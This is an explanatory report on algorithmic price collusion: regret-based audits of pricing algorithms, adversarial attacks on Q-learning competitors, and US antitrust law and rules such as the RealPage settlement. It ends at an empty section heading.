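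### Markets where the dearer seller still makes sales

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend their theorems to logit demand, where seller $i$ sells to a share

$$\frac{e^{\tau p_j}}{e^{\tau p_i} + e^{\tau p_j}}$$

of buyers and $\tau$ measures how sensitive buyers are to price. Random pricing now earns the rival at least 1/128 a round for any value of $\tau$. This doesn't always mean that prices are above the competitive level, which is about $2/\tau$ and can be high when buyers care little about price. But the true effect is much larger than the bound. If $\tau$ is 20, the competitive price is 0.10. A learner facing uniformly random prices would again settle at about 0.50, and buyers would pay about 0.38 on average.

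In both models every buyer buys something, and the monopoly price is the top of the price list. The rival has less power in the linear market of the previous section, where high prices drive buyers away. The competitive price there is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. The rival's best fixed price is about 0.457, and the learner responds with 0.419. The rival's profit rises from 0.144 to 0.146, and the learner's to 0.158.

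### The rival's regret

In the winner-takes-all market, the learner charges just under 1 in almost every round. The rival earned 0.37 a round, but it would have won every buyer and earned almost 1 a round if it had always charged slightly less than the learner. Its best-in-hindsight regret is therefore about 0.63 a round, or 0.61 on the paper's grid of 100 prices. Its calibrated regret is the same, because one price is the best substitute for every price it used, so the rival would easily fail either test.

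The linear market is different, as a comparison with a seller that simply posts the monopoly price shows:

| Market | Rival's price | Learner's price | Rival's profit | Rival's competitive profit | Rival's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | random, 0.37 to 1 | just under 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 or less | 0.63 |
| Linear demand | 0.457 | 0.419 | 0.146 | 0.144 | 0.002 |
| Linear demand | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.064 | 0.144 | 0.114 |

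A rival that leads prices up to 0.457 has a regret of 0.002, less than 2 percent of its profit. It would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.006, the size of the undercutting gain in the first section's example. The harm is also much smaller, because the two prices rise by only 14 and 5 percent.

Applying only the weaker test to the rival wouldn't always be enough, even in a winner-takes-all market, as the example by Maiti and colleagues in the previous section showed.

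### Whether high prices without threats are collusion

Many economists would not call this collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts the economist Joseph Harrington's influential 2018 argument that collusion consists of strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. On this view, high prices alone do not amount to collusion, because sellers may charge them after failing to optimise.

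Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that their example involves neither threats nor a failure to optimise. The rival can't punish the learner, because it doesn't react to what the learner does. Both sellers are optimising, because neither could earn more by switching to another algorithm. The researchers suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats.

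The argument depends on whether a seller optimises against its opponent's algorithm or against the prices its opponent actually charged. The rival's distribution is the best reply to the learner's algorithm, which would respond to constant undercutting by lowering its price. It is a very poor reply to the learner's actual prices, and regret measures only how well a seller did against those. The rival earns 0.37 because it holds back from undercutting and the learner reacts by charging more. A cartel member also gives up immediate sales because of how others will react. So although the example contains no threat, the rival's restraint is much like the conduct the regret standard was designed to detect.

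Other evidence also suggests that high prices don't require threats. The sellers that Baek and colleagues studied reach high prices because their demand models leave out rivals. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) analyses two firms whose algorithms update both the parameters of several pricing models and the weight given to each model. Both firms care only about current profit, so threats of later punishment can't influence them, but their prices still repeatedly rise to collusive levels.

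A rule against threats would miss all of these cases. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), for example, proposes adding a penalty to a seller's learning rule so that high prices sustained by retaliation are no longer a stable outcome. That could help with the Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues simulated, but not with a rival that draws its prices from a fixed distribution, because that rival never retaliates.

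### Whether the rival should be liable

Hartline and colleagues replied in 2025 that they study which outcomes a regulator can exclude, whereas Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study what causes high prices. The rival would fail Hartline and colleagues' audit because it has high calibrated regret. The two groups don't dispute the mathematics, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that both sellers have to comply to keep prices competitive.

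The disagreement is about whether a regulator should punish the rival. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, told Quanta Magazine, "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb." He pointed out that being dumb has not historically been illegal, and he doesn't claim to know what regulators should do. The economist Mallesh Pai said that without a threat or an agreement, a regulator would find it very hard to object to a price.

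Hartline would ban all pricing algorithms except those with vanishing calibrated regret. He described collusion to the magazine as "a two-way thing" and said that a single seller must always have some way not to collude. On this view, the learner is innocent even though it earns as much as the rival, because it meets the standard. Hartline does not regard the example as algorithmic collusion, and he accepts that his rule would not prevent every bad outcome when compliant algorithms compete with humans.

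As for Roth's worry, Hartline counts even an ignorant seller as non-competitive. Nisan and Zerah similarly consider sellers that use dominated prices either irresponsible or engaged in some kind of long-term cooperation.

But regret can be a poor guide to blame. In the linear market, the seller that posts 0.80 has about fifty times the regret of the one that posts 0.457. Yet the seller at 0.80 loses more than half of its competitive profit by its mistake, while the one at 0.457 profits from raising the price. If the regulator wants to punish sellers for exploiting their market power, a regret test wrongly treats the seller at 0.80 as the worse offender. That ranking makes more sense if the aim is to protect buyers, who pay far more because of that seller. A regulator that wanted to spare incompetent sellers could also check whether the seller earned more than it would have at competitive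 prices, but it would then need to estimate demand.

### Which sellers to test first

In a winner-takes-all market, a regulator that can't test every seller may be wrong to start with the most profitable one. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* gives an example in which one seller charges one price step less than 1 and wins every sale, while the others charge 1 because they fear punishment from each other if they cut their prices. If the regulator forces the winning seller to adopt a no-regret algorithm, that seller will keep charging the same price, since it already has the whole market. Forcing one of the others to adopt one would break the arrangement, because that seller would start to undercut.

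The paper therefore suggests testing less profitable sellers too. This helps only if the remaining sellers don't adapt their strategies to the compliant seller. The problem is less severe in markets with three or more sellers, where two sellers with vanishing calibrated regret are enough to keep profits low.

### Attacks on a competitor's algorithm

MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that a single firm with a better pricing algorithm can start a price rise without any collusion, so they consider the policy problem much broader than collusion. By contrast, the Q-learning firms in *Learning to Charge More* settle at the collusive price only if every firm's algorithm favours it, because a single exception moves the market away from that price.

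This power comes partly from commitment. In *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), each of two sellers chooses a rule that sets its price according to the other's price. The rules then react to each other mechanically until, at a random time, one seller can revise its own. Both sellers always earn more than under competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider this work the closest to their own because in both, deploying an algorithm commits a seller for a while.

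*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a market in which only one firm has such an algorithm and can change its prices faster than its competitor. That firm chooses a lasting rule that makes high prices the competitor's best choice, even if the competitor maximises short-run profit and could not take part in a cartel. The faster firm can earn more than it would under full collusion, and consumers can be worse off. In the paper's simulations with a competitor that uses a learning rule, prices quickly reached the same outcome. Unlike the fixed distribution, this strategy depends on reacting to the competitor, so a rule against threats might cover it.

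Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, tested attacks on three Q-learners from earlier studies. Each victim had finished training and no longer changed its strategy. The attacker varied its own price and recorded how the victim responded to every pair of prices it could reach, which took fewer than 1,800 rounds. It then calculated which sequence of prices would be most profitable, either for itself or for both sellers together. Average profits per round were as follows:

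| Victim's algorithm and market | Victim, selfish attack | Attacker, selfish attack | Each seller, shared attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart, winner takes all | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Klein, winner takes all with linear demand | 0 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues, logit demand | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

The selfish attack earns the attacker more, but it gives the victim a strong reason to retrain its algorithm or switch it off. When the victim retrained, it recovered its profits, but repeated rounds of attack and retraining slowly reduced profits overall. An attacker may therefore prefer to share the gains. Rocher and colleagues call this "adversarial collusion", and they made it work against two victims at once. They warn that it may fall outside existing competition law because the attacker acts alone.

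These victims would get a different result on a regret test than the compliant learner. In the first market, the shared attack leads both sellers to charge about 0.60 and split the buyers, so each earns about 0.30. Either could have earned 0.56 by cutting its price one step, or 0.04, so both have a regret of about 0.26 a round and would fail. If the victim switched to a learner with vanishing calibrated regret, the attacker could use the fixed distribution instead, and each seller would earn about 0.35. Buyers would pay more than before the switch, but only the attacker would fail the test.

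## Auditing calibrated regret from sales data

A regulator has to measure each seller's regret to fail the attacker and pass the victim. A seller's records don't include what it would have sold at other prices, so the regulator has to estimate those sales. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed an audit that does this, and they refined it in 2025. The audit uses one seller's records and needs no information about its rivals.

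### From sales records to regret

For each round, the seller provides the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability its software assigned to each possible price. With these probabilities, an auditor can treat the seller's price changes as small experiments. Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers could use modern cryptography to prove they drew their prices from the stated probabilities.

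Let $\pi^t(p)$ be the probability of price $p$ in round $t$. If the seller charged $p$ in that round and sold $x^t$, the audit estimates sales at $p$ as

$$\hat{x}^t(p) = \frac{x^t}{\pi^t(p)},$$

and it estimates sales at every other price the seller might have charged as zero. A price with a 10 percent chance comes up in about one round in ten, and each sale then counts as ten. The estimate for a single round is useless, but the average over many rounds is right.

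The simpler method of dividing sales at a price by the number of rounds at that price can give a badly wrong estimate of average sales. Suppose half of all days are busy, and a seller charging 0.50 sells 0.6 units a round on busy days and 0.2 on quiet ones, for an average of 0.4. If the software charges 0.50 with probability 0.9 on busy days and 0.1 on quiet days, the simple method gives 0.56, because most of the rounds at 0.50 fall on busy days. Weighting by the probabilities gives the correct average of 0.4.

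For an assumed cost $c$, the estimated profit at price $p$ is $\hat{u}^t(p) = (p-c)\,\hat{x}^t(p)$. The audit uses these profits to estimate calibrated regret, the stronger measure:

$$\tilde{R}(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_p \max_q \sum_t \pi^t(p)\,\bigl(\hat{u}^t(q) - \hat{u}^t(p)\bigr).$$

This adds up, over all prices $p$, the gain from the best single substitute $q$.

Here is a small example. A seller can charge 0.50, 0.60 or 0.70, and its software uses the same probabilities in each of 1,000 rounds:

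| Price | Probability | Rounds | Sales | Estimated sales per round | Profit per round at cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 800 | 240 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The 40 sales at 0.50 count as 400, or 0.4 per round. The best substitute for both higher prices is 0.50. Replacing 0.60 with it gains 0.01 in 80 percent of rounds, and replacing 0.70 with it gains 0.04 in 10 percent, so estimated regret is $0.008 + 0.004 = 0.012$ per round.

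### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit worked only if the seller gave every price a positive probability in every round. This requirement is demanding because a seller may have private reasons to avoid some prices, or may simply prefer 2.99 to 3.00.

The 2025 version drops this requirement. If the seller had no chance of charging a price in some round, the audit assumes the highest possible sales at that price. Since sales never rise with price, this is the amount the seller would have sold at the next lower price it might have charged or, if there is no such price, the amount sold if everyone bought. Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the records.

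Suppose the seller in the example had never tried 0.70 and had charged 0.60 in 90 percent of rounds. The audit would credit 0.70 with sales of 0.3 and a profit of 0.18. Replacing 0.60 would then gain 0.03, replacing 0.50 would gain 0.02, and estimated regret would be 0.029 instead of 0.012.

The records would look the same whether sales at 0.70 were really 0.2 or 0.3, so a test that reliably fails sellers with high regret has to allow for 0.3, even if the seller had good reason to think 0.70 was too high. Hartline and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their audit is at least as permissive as any test that reliably fails high-regret sellers. They put the burden on the seller to produce enough information to show that it is competitive.

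A seller can still skip prices that would earn too little even under these assumptions. In the running example, seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and a competitive profit of 0.159. Suppose its rival charges 0.55. Even if seller 1 sold to every buyer at 0.25, it would earn only 0.15, so it can skip all prices up to 0.25. If it sometimes tries 0.75, it can also skip all higher prices. It then has to keep trying only 10 of the 19 prices.

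### Unknown costs and the pass mark

The regulator usually knows only a range for the seller's cost, so the audit calculates pessimistic regret for every cost in the range and takes the lowest result as the seller's plausible regret. This calculation is easy because the estimated gain from each substitution is a linear function of cost. The approach adapts a method that Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) developed in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* to infer what a click is worth to an advertiser.

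In the three-price example, estimated regret is 0.012 at a cost of 0.1 but 0.002 at any cost from 0.2 to 0.4. In that range, 0.60 is the best price, and the remaining regret comes from trying the other two prices.

Finally, the audit adds a margin for sampling error. With $k$ possible prices, a maximum price of $\bar{p}$ and an allowed error probability of $\alpha$, the margin is

$$\delta = \frac{k\bar{p}}{T}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{\pi^t_{\min}}+1\right)^2},$$

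where $\pi^t_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in round $t$. If the target regret is $r$, the seller passes if its plausible regret plus $\delta$ is at most $2r$.

In the example, a target of 0.006 gives a limit of 0.012. If the regulator knows that the cost is 0.1, the seller fails no matter how many rounds it continues this behavior. If the cost could be 0.2, the seller can pass once the margin falls to 0.010. The margin is 2.5 after 1,000 rounds, more than three times the highest price, and it takes about 63 million rounds to fall to 0.010.

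### How many rounds the audit needs

Hartline and colleagues give a sufficient number of rounds for any seller whose positive probabilities never fall below $\underline{\pi}$:

$$T \ge 2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2 .$$

With that many rounds, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least $2r$ at every cost in the range fails with probability at least $1-\alpha$. There is no guarantee for sellers in between.

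For 10 prices up to 1, a target of 0.01, a minimum probability of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives

$$2 \times 8.29 \times 1{,}000^2 \times 101^2 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{11}$$

rounds. A seller with a million customers a day would need more than 460 years. Even this seems too low for the first guarantee by a factor of four, because the proof uses a margin of $r/2$ and the stated number of rounds only brings the margin down to $r$.

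These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, but much less data may be enough. The proof allows for the largest possible error in every round, which would require a sale at a rarely tried price each time. It also limits the error for each price to a tenth of the total, as if all ten could be wrong in the same direction. In the three-price example, the margin is about a hundred times the standard error of the estimate. A rough calculation based on the variance of the estimates, still allowing for any pattern of demand, gives about 50 million rounds for the ten-price case. The seller with a million customers a day would have that in under two months. Hartline and colleagues list a better bound as an open problem and consider the audit suitable mainly for online markets with frequent transactions.

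The seller or the regulator can also reduce the rounds needed by changing the inputs. Doubling the target regret cuts the number of rounds to a quarter, and halving the number of prices cuts it to a quarter or slightly less. Raising the minimum probability of each price from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts it by a factor of 23, but the seller would then choose at random among the ten prices half the time.

Charging random prices lowers a seller's profit, which adds to its regret. Hartline and colleagues (2024) show how to make any good algorithm auditable by charging a uniformly random price in a share $k\underline{\pi}$ of rounds and following the algorithm otherwise. They prove that this adds at most $k\underline{\pi}$ to regret per round. With 10 prices and a minimum probability of 0.01, that limit is 0.1, ten times the target of 0.01. The actual increase is usually smaller. If seller 1 in the running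 example could charge 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a random price would earn it about 0.07 less than its best price, so randomising in a tenth of its rounds would add about 0.007 to its regret, which is still most of the target.

The margin depends on the square of $1/\pi^t_{\min}$, so one round in which the software gave some price a one-in-a-billion chance would raise the margin from 0.013 to about 0.41, even in a record of 100 billion rounds. Multiplicative weights routinely gives bad prices tiny probabilities, so a seller that uses it would have to either set a minimum probability or round the smallest ones down to zero and accept the pessimistic assumption about those prices.

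Many sellers don't record the probability of their software choosing each price. Hartline and colleagues suggest estimating it from how often the price appears in a time window, which works if the software changes its behaviour slowly. Their proof helps only if the change is very slow. With 10 prices and a million rounds, it guarantees accuracy only to within about 0.04, even if no probability moves by more than a millionth per round. A regulator would also need a way to check that the software changes slowly, and nobody has yet designed one.

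### A Q-learner that looks competitive

Not knowing the sellers' costs is a bigger problem, because more data doesn't solve it. Hartline and colleagues show this with two Q-learners in the running example, where the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2. These Q-learners don't remember the previous round, so they can't punish each other, and they reach high prices through errors in their estimates. Each tries a random price in 1 percent of rounds. The researchers ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each.

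In most runs, prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in equilibrium. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, seller 1 fails the audit if the regulator knows its cost and passes if the regulator can't rule out a cost of 0.3.

Against a rival at 0.65, seller 1 sells $0.939 - p$ a round at any price $p$ up to 0.65, so its best price at cost $c$ is $(0.939 + c)/2$. At a cost of 0.26, that is 0.60, the price seller 1 charged. With the true demand in place of the estimates, regret was lowest at an assumed cost of about 0.25.

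About half of the 0.012 seems to be noise, since the true gain from undercutting is 0.006. Seller 1 tried each of its other prices only about 500 times, and picking the best of many noisy estimates exaggerates the gain. The researchers also compared the estimates with the threshold without adding the margin. With so little exploration, the margin at 95 percent confidence would be about 150, so this seller would fail the full rule at any assumed cost. The simulation is best read as showing what would happen with far more data.

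To catch this seller, the regulator needs a good upper limit on its cost. If the regulator knows demand exactly and uses a tolerance of 0.003, it has to rule out costs above about 0.15. A price cut brings extra sales, which are worth less to a seller with higher costs, so the higher the assumed cost, the smaller the regret for not cutting the price. A lower limit on cost therefore doesn't help. The regulator could mistake even a full cartel for competition. In the linear market from the section on two learning sellers, two sellers with no costs that both charge the monopoly price of 0.80 charge exactly the same prices as two competitive sellers with costs of 0.53.

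Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. They also suggest that firms selling pricing software could have to log the costs their clients enter. A log would solve the simulated case, because both Q-learners used their true costs, but it would also give a seller a reason to enter a false cost. The researchers don't count false entries as algorithmic collusion, since the seller, not the software, would be responsible for the high price.

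### What a failed audit means

The audit evaluates the record of one run, not the software. Suppose a seller's software secretly tosses a coin before the first round to choose between a cartel strategy and a competitive one, then never switches. If it runs the competitive one, the seller passes, and Hartline and colleagues would let it pass even if the regulator had evidence of the coin toss.

The proof that sales records can't reveal the regret of the software as a whole also relies on the coin toss. The records come from only one of the two strategies, so an estimate based on them can't approach the average regret of the two, however many rounds there are. This matters less if many sellers use the same software, because a regulator that audited all of them would catch about half.

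An honest seller with a bad algorithm fails the audit because its high prices look the same in the records as deliberate ones. Hartline and colleagues accept this outcome. But honest sellers with good algorithms can also fail if they have too few sales or tried too few prices. If a regulator treated every failure as a violation, it would punish many sellers just for being small. It would make more sense to treat a failure as inconclusive when the margin of error alone exceeds the regret limit.

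### Pricing wrappers and bidding screens

A firm that uses Chassang and Ortner's pricing wrapper, the second program that sets its actual prices, doesn't have to prove anything with its records. The wrapper keeps calibrated regret low by design, so the regulator only has to check that the firm is running it. The audit assumes a firm's cost is fixed, but the wrapper allows it to change from round to round by keeping separate accounts for each level of cost.

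The wrapper still needs data, because it has to test prices to estimate what they would earn, and its guarantee also holds only in the long run. It relies on the firm's reported costs, so a firm that exaggerated them could still overcharge. But a small shop can't fail the audit for lack of sales if the rule only requires it to run the wrapper, which makes this rule fairer to small sellers. The shop does give up some control, since the wrapper overrides its software whenever another price seems likely, based on the records, to earn more.

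Neither method allows for good reasons to give up profit today, such as an introductory discount. A firm may also charge more than its most profitable price when it has a backlog of orders. Chassang and Ortner see this as a practical difficulty for their proposal, and it applies to the audit too.

The wrapper grew out of research on procurement auctions, in which firms bid for contracts. In 2022, Chassang and three colleagues published a test for uncompetitive bidding and applied it to real auctions. As Hartline and colleagues describe it, the analyst has every firm's bids and knows the rules, so can work out how often a firm would have won with different bids without any randomising. A firm's costs may differ from one contract to the next, so the analyst checks what would have happened if the firm had changed all its bids by the same percentage. For example, if a firm could have raised every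 bid by 2 percent without losing a contract, it would have made more profit by doing so, whatever its costs were. Its bids could be too low in this way if the other bidders had agreed to lose.

These screens need much less data from each firm than the audit does, but they are hard to apply to shops because a regulator would need every seller's prices and a model of how buyers choose between products. The audit requires neither and assumes only that raising a price never increases sales.

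| Method | Whose data | How it finds the profit at other prices | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | one seller's | estimates it from random price changes | fixed, within a known range |
| Pricing wrapper | one seller's | tries out prices itself | may vary, reported by the firm |
| Bidding screens | every bidder's | calculates it from the auction rules | may vary, unknown |

### Regret in real auctions

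The best evidence on how much regret real algorithms have comes from search advertising auctions. Nekipelov and colleagues studied advertisers on Microsoft's Bing, who bid for positions next to search results and pay when someone clicks. The researchers could calculate what any other bid would have won and cost, but they didn't know what a click was worth to the advertiser.

For each alternative bid, the method calculates how the advertiser's average clicks and payment would have changed. Each calculation gives a lower bound on regret that is linear in the value of a click. Together, the bounds determine which pairs of value and regret are consistent with the bids. The method selects the pair with the smallest regret, just as the audit picks the cost most favourable to the seller. It uses best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker measure.

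The researchers applied their method to one week of bids from nine accounts in the same industry. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because these were probably using software. In each account, about 30 percent of the listings (individual ads with their own bids) had regret that was negative or close to zero. Regret for the rest was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40 percent, where 40 percent means the advertiser earned 60 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 percent below their inferred value.

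If these had been sellers, about six listings in ten would have failed a test that allowed best-in-hindsight regret of up to 5 percent of profit. Calibrated regret is always at least as high as best-in-hindsight regret. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) points out that choosing the most favourable value makes the inferred regret a lower bound on the actual regret, so the true figures may be worse.

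Nothing in the study suggests that these advertisers were colluding. Nekipelov and colleagues think that the listings with high regret were still learning. In one of their examples, a listing's bid was rising during the week, perhaps because the advertiser was experimenting. The market was also changing quickly, with new campaigns starting every day. Online sellers often work in similar conditions, so a regulator that audited a week of their sales would probably fail many sellers that were only slow to learn. Auditing a longer period would give sellers time to settle, but they may never do so in a market that keeps changing.

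Later work on Bing data gives more support to regret as a description of behaviour. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, found that models of bidders as no-regret learners predict bids better than models in which bidders always best respond to their competition. Adding a preference for ad visibility to the models improved the predictions further. If an audit counts only profit, an advertiser with this preference may appear to have regret when it is getting what it wants, and would be penalised for it.

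## Laws on algorithmic pricing and the place of a regret test

No competition authority appears to have adopted a regret standard, and under American antitrust law high regret would not be illegal in itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff must prove an agreement. Sellers who keep prices high just by watching each other, which lawyers call tacit collusion, generally break no law.

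### Why the law requires an agreement

Tacit collusion can raise prices as much as an express cartel. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, gives two reasons why it is still lawful. First, it is hard to prove, because prices that move together may only show that each firm responded sensibly to the same market conditions. Second, courts have no good remedy, because they could only regulate prices or limit their publication, and both would do more harm than good. Sethi argues that pricing algorithms help courts overcome both problems.

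A regret test is one way to distinguish hotels that all charge more on weekdays from sellers that price against their own short-run interest. It also gives a court a remedy, because the court can order a firm to keep its calibrated regret low without setting the firm's price.

For now, the agreement requirement protects a lot of pricing software. Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* gives the example of an algorithm that monitors and reacts to competitors' prices, which is hard to challenge legally without an actual agreement. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that Las Vegas hotels did not violate Section 1 by independently using the same pricing software, as the National Law Review reports. Stucke (2023) told the Senate that plaintiffs might lose even after proving that competitors used the same algorithm and that it raised prices above the competitive level.

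### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, a court judges it in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, which applies to price fixing between competitors, the agreement is illegal whatever its effects, even if the prices were reasonable. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market, and the defendants can respond that it had benefits. Courts disagree about which rule applies to shared pricing software. In 2023, the judge hearing renters' claims against RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, chose the rule of reason. In 2024, a judge in Seattle applied the per se rule to similar claims against Yardi, another supplier.

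In a per se case, a regret test could be used only to help prove the agreement. Courts accept circumstantial evidence, including conduct that would be against a firm's interest unless its competitors were doing the same. High regret looks like evidence of this kind, but courts also accept that a firm may avoid a price cut for fear of starting a price war. A regret test leaves out that risk by design. Low regret would not be a defence if the plaintiff had other proof of an agreement.

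Regret would be more useful under the rule of reason, as evidence that shared software led sellers to charge more than their own best price. But it would not measure the harm to buyers, so a court would still need an estimate of competitive prices. In the linear market of the earlier sections, a seller that led prices up to 0.457 had a regret of only 0.002.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is probably the existing law closest to a regret standard. It prohibits unfair methods of competition and doesn't mention agreements. In 1984, a federal appeals court held that the Commission cannot use it against parallel pricing without further evidence of wrongdoing, such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. A failed regret test might help to show that a seller had no such reason, although the seller could again reply that it feared a price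 war.

### The RealPage settlement

The U.S. Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords made two kinds of agreement under Section 1, one to share sensitive data through RealPage's software and the other to use the software knowing that it would align their rents. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software.

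RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting anything. The terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) mostly restrict data:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally can't use nonpublic data from competing landlords.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Existing models can't identify geographic effects more precisely than by state, and any new models trained on such data can't go below the national level.
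- Any automatic limit on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and RealPage can't discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation.

The 12-month limit is much stricter than earlier federal guidance. According to JD Supra's *California Zeroes in on Common Pricing Algorithms*, federal agencies used to tolerate exchanges of data more than three months old if enough firms contributed and a third party managed and aggregated the data. They withdrew that guidance in February 2023.

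RealPage agreed to follow the terms even before the court approved them, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years. The U.S. Department of Justice has also announced proposed settlements with three large landlords, Cortland and Greystar before the RealPage deal and LivCor after it. In a separate private case, a federal court approved a settlement that gives renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states wants to pursue its own claims. The District of Columbia's case also continues, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

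The federal settlement does not limit how high rents can go. A landlord could have high regret while complying fully with the settlement, or no regret while illegally using a competitor's data.

### City, state and federal rules

Legislators have also concentrated on shared data and shared software:

| Measure | What it prohibits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco ordinance | Selling or using software that sets rents with competitors' nonpublic data | Passed in 2024 |
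| California AB 325 | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York S7882 | Setting rents on the advice of software that combines data from two or more landlords | Took effect in December 2025 |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act | Using or distributing any pricing algorithm that uses competitors' nonpublic data or was trained on it | Bill introduced in 2025 |

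California and New York were the first states to restrict algorithmic pricing, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). A company that violates New York's law faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual faces up to four years in prison. California's law covers every industry but applies only where there is an agreement or coercion. It helps plaintiffs mainly by letting them start a case without alleging facts that rule out independent action. A stricter California bill on confidential competitor data failed (Mondaq, *New Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing Enacted in New York and California*).

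The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, goes furthest. Courts would presume an agreement if two or more competitors used an algorithm that broke the data rule. A seller could rebut this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that it didn't know, or couldn't reasonably have known, about the data. The penalty would be at least $10,000 a day or the full price of everything sold using the algorithm.

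The bill also includes an audit, which would give a firm 30 days to explain how its algorithm works and where its data come from. The audit could not measure regret, because the firm would not have to report its sales or the probability of each price. Congress had not acted on the bill by March 2026, according to PYMNTS. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

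In a 2018 working paper, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority judged that competitors sharing one algorithm posed a more immediate risk than separate algorithms learning to collude. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, quotes the authority's warning about many firms using the same algorithm. American legislators have since put a similar priority on shared algorithms.

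### Why learning creates useful information

In July 2026, Hartline and colleagues argued that these American measures conflict with the way competitive algorithms learn. Their argument uses the information-value-free equilibrium, the correlated equilibrium described earlier in which the correlation is not useful to the players. For every player $i$, some fixed action $a_i^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})].$$

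Every Nash equilibrium meets the condition, because players who choose independently learn nothing about each other from their own actions. Learners can reach such an equilibrium only if their calibrated regret vanishes and their best-in-hindsight regret does not stay below zero.

A simple example shows why these two requirements can conflict. A learner has three actions, and their payoffs change halfway through 1,000 rounds:

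| Rounds | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| 501 to 1,000 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than 0 in total. If we ignore the small regret that real learners have, a learner that avoids calibrated regret however the payoffs develop must play action 1 in the first half, because the first set of payoffs might have lasted for the whole game. That earns it 250.

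After the change, the agent can play action 1 for at most 250 more rounds. Any more would make its total from action 1 negative, and it would have done better to play action 3 instead. It can't switch to action 3, because action 2 now pays more in every round. It therefore plays action 2 for at least 250 rounds and finishes with at least 250 points. Its best-in-hindsight regret is at most −0.25 a round, so it must have used valuable information.

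The learner adapted when its own payoffs changed, so its choice of action now reveals something about which half of the game it is in, even though nobody sent it this information.

In the full theorem, a second learner replaces the fixed schedule. It must be what Hartline and colleagues call a smooth learner, which moves gradually between two actions with almost equal payoffs. For example, suppose multiplicative weights runs for a million rounds with a learning rate of 0.005, and one action's payoff is 0.0004 higher than another's. The probability of the worse action falls from 50 percent at the start to 27 percent halfway through and 12 percent at the end. The payoffs of a learner facing it therefore drift, much as in the table.

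For any such pair of learners and each length of play, there is a game in which the record stays a fixed distance from every information-value-free equilibrium, and therefore from every Nash equilibrium. Follow the Perturbed Leader and online gradient ascent are also smooth, as are the versions of all three algorithms that Blum and Mansour's conversion produces.

These games, which Hartline and colleagues designed to make learning difficult, are not models of ordinary markets. If two sellers settle at one pair of competitive prices, neither price carries information about the other. But a regulator can't assume that sellers in every market will settle this way, so the theorem is a good argument against banning all valuable information.

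### What the laws actually prohibit

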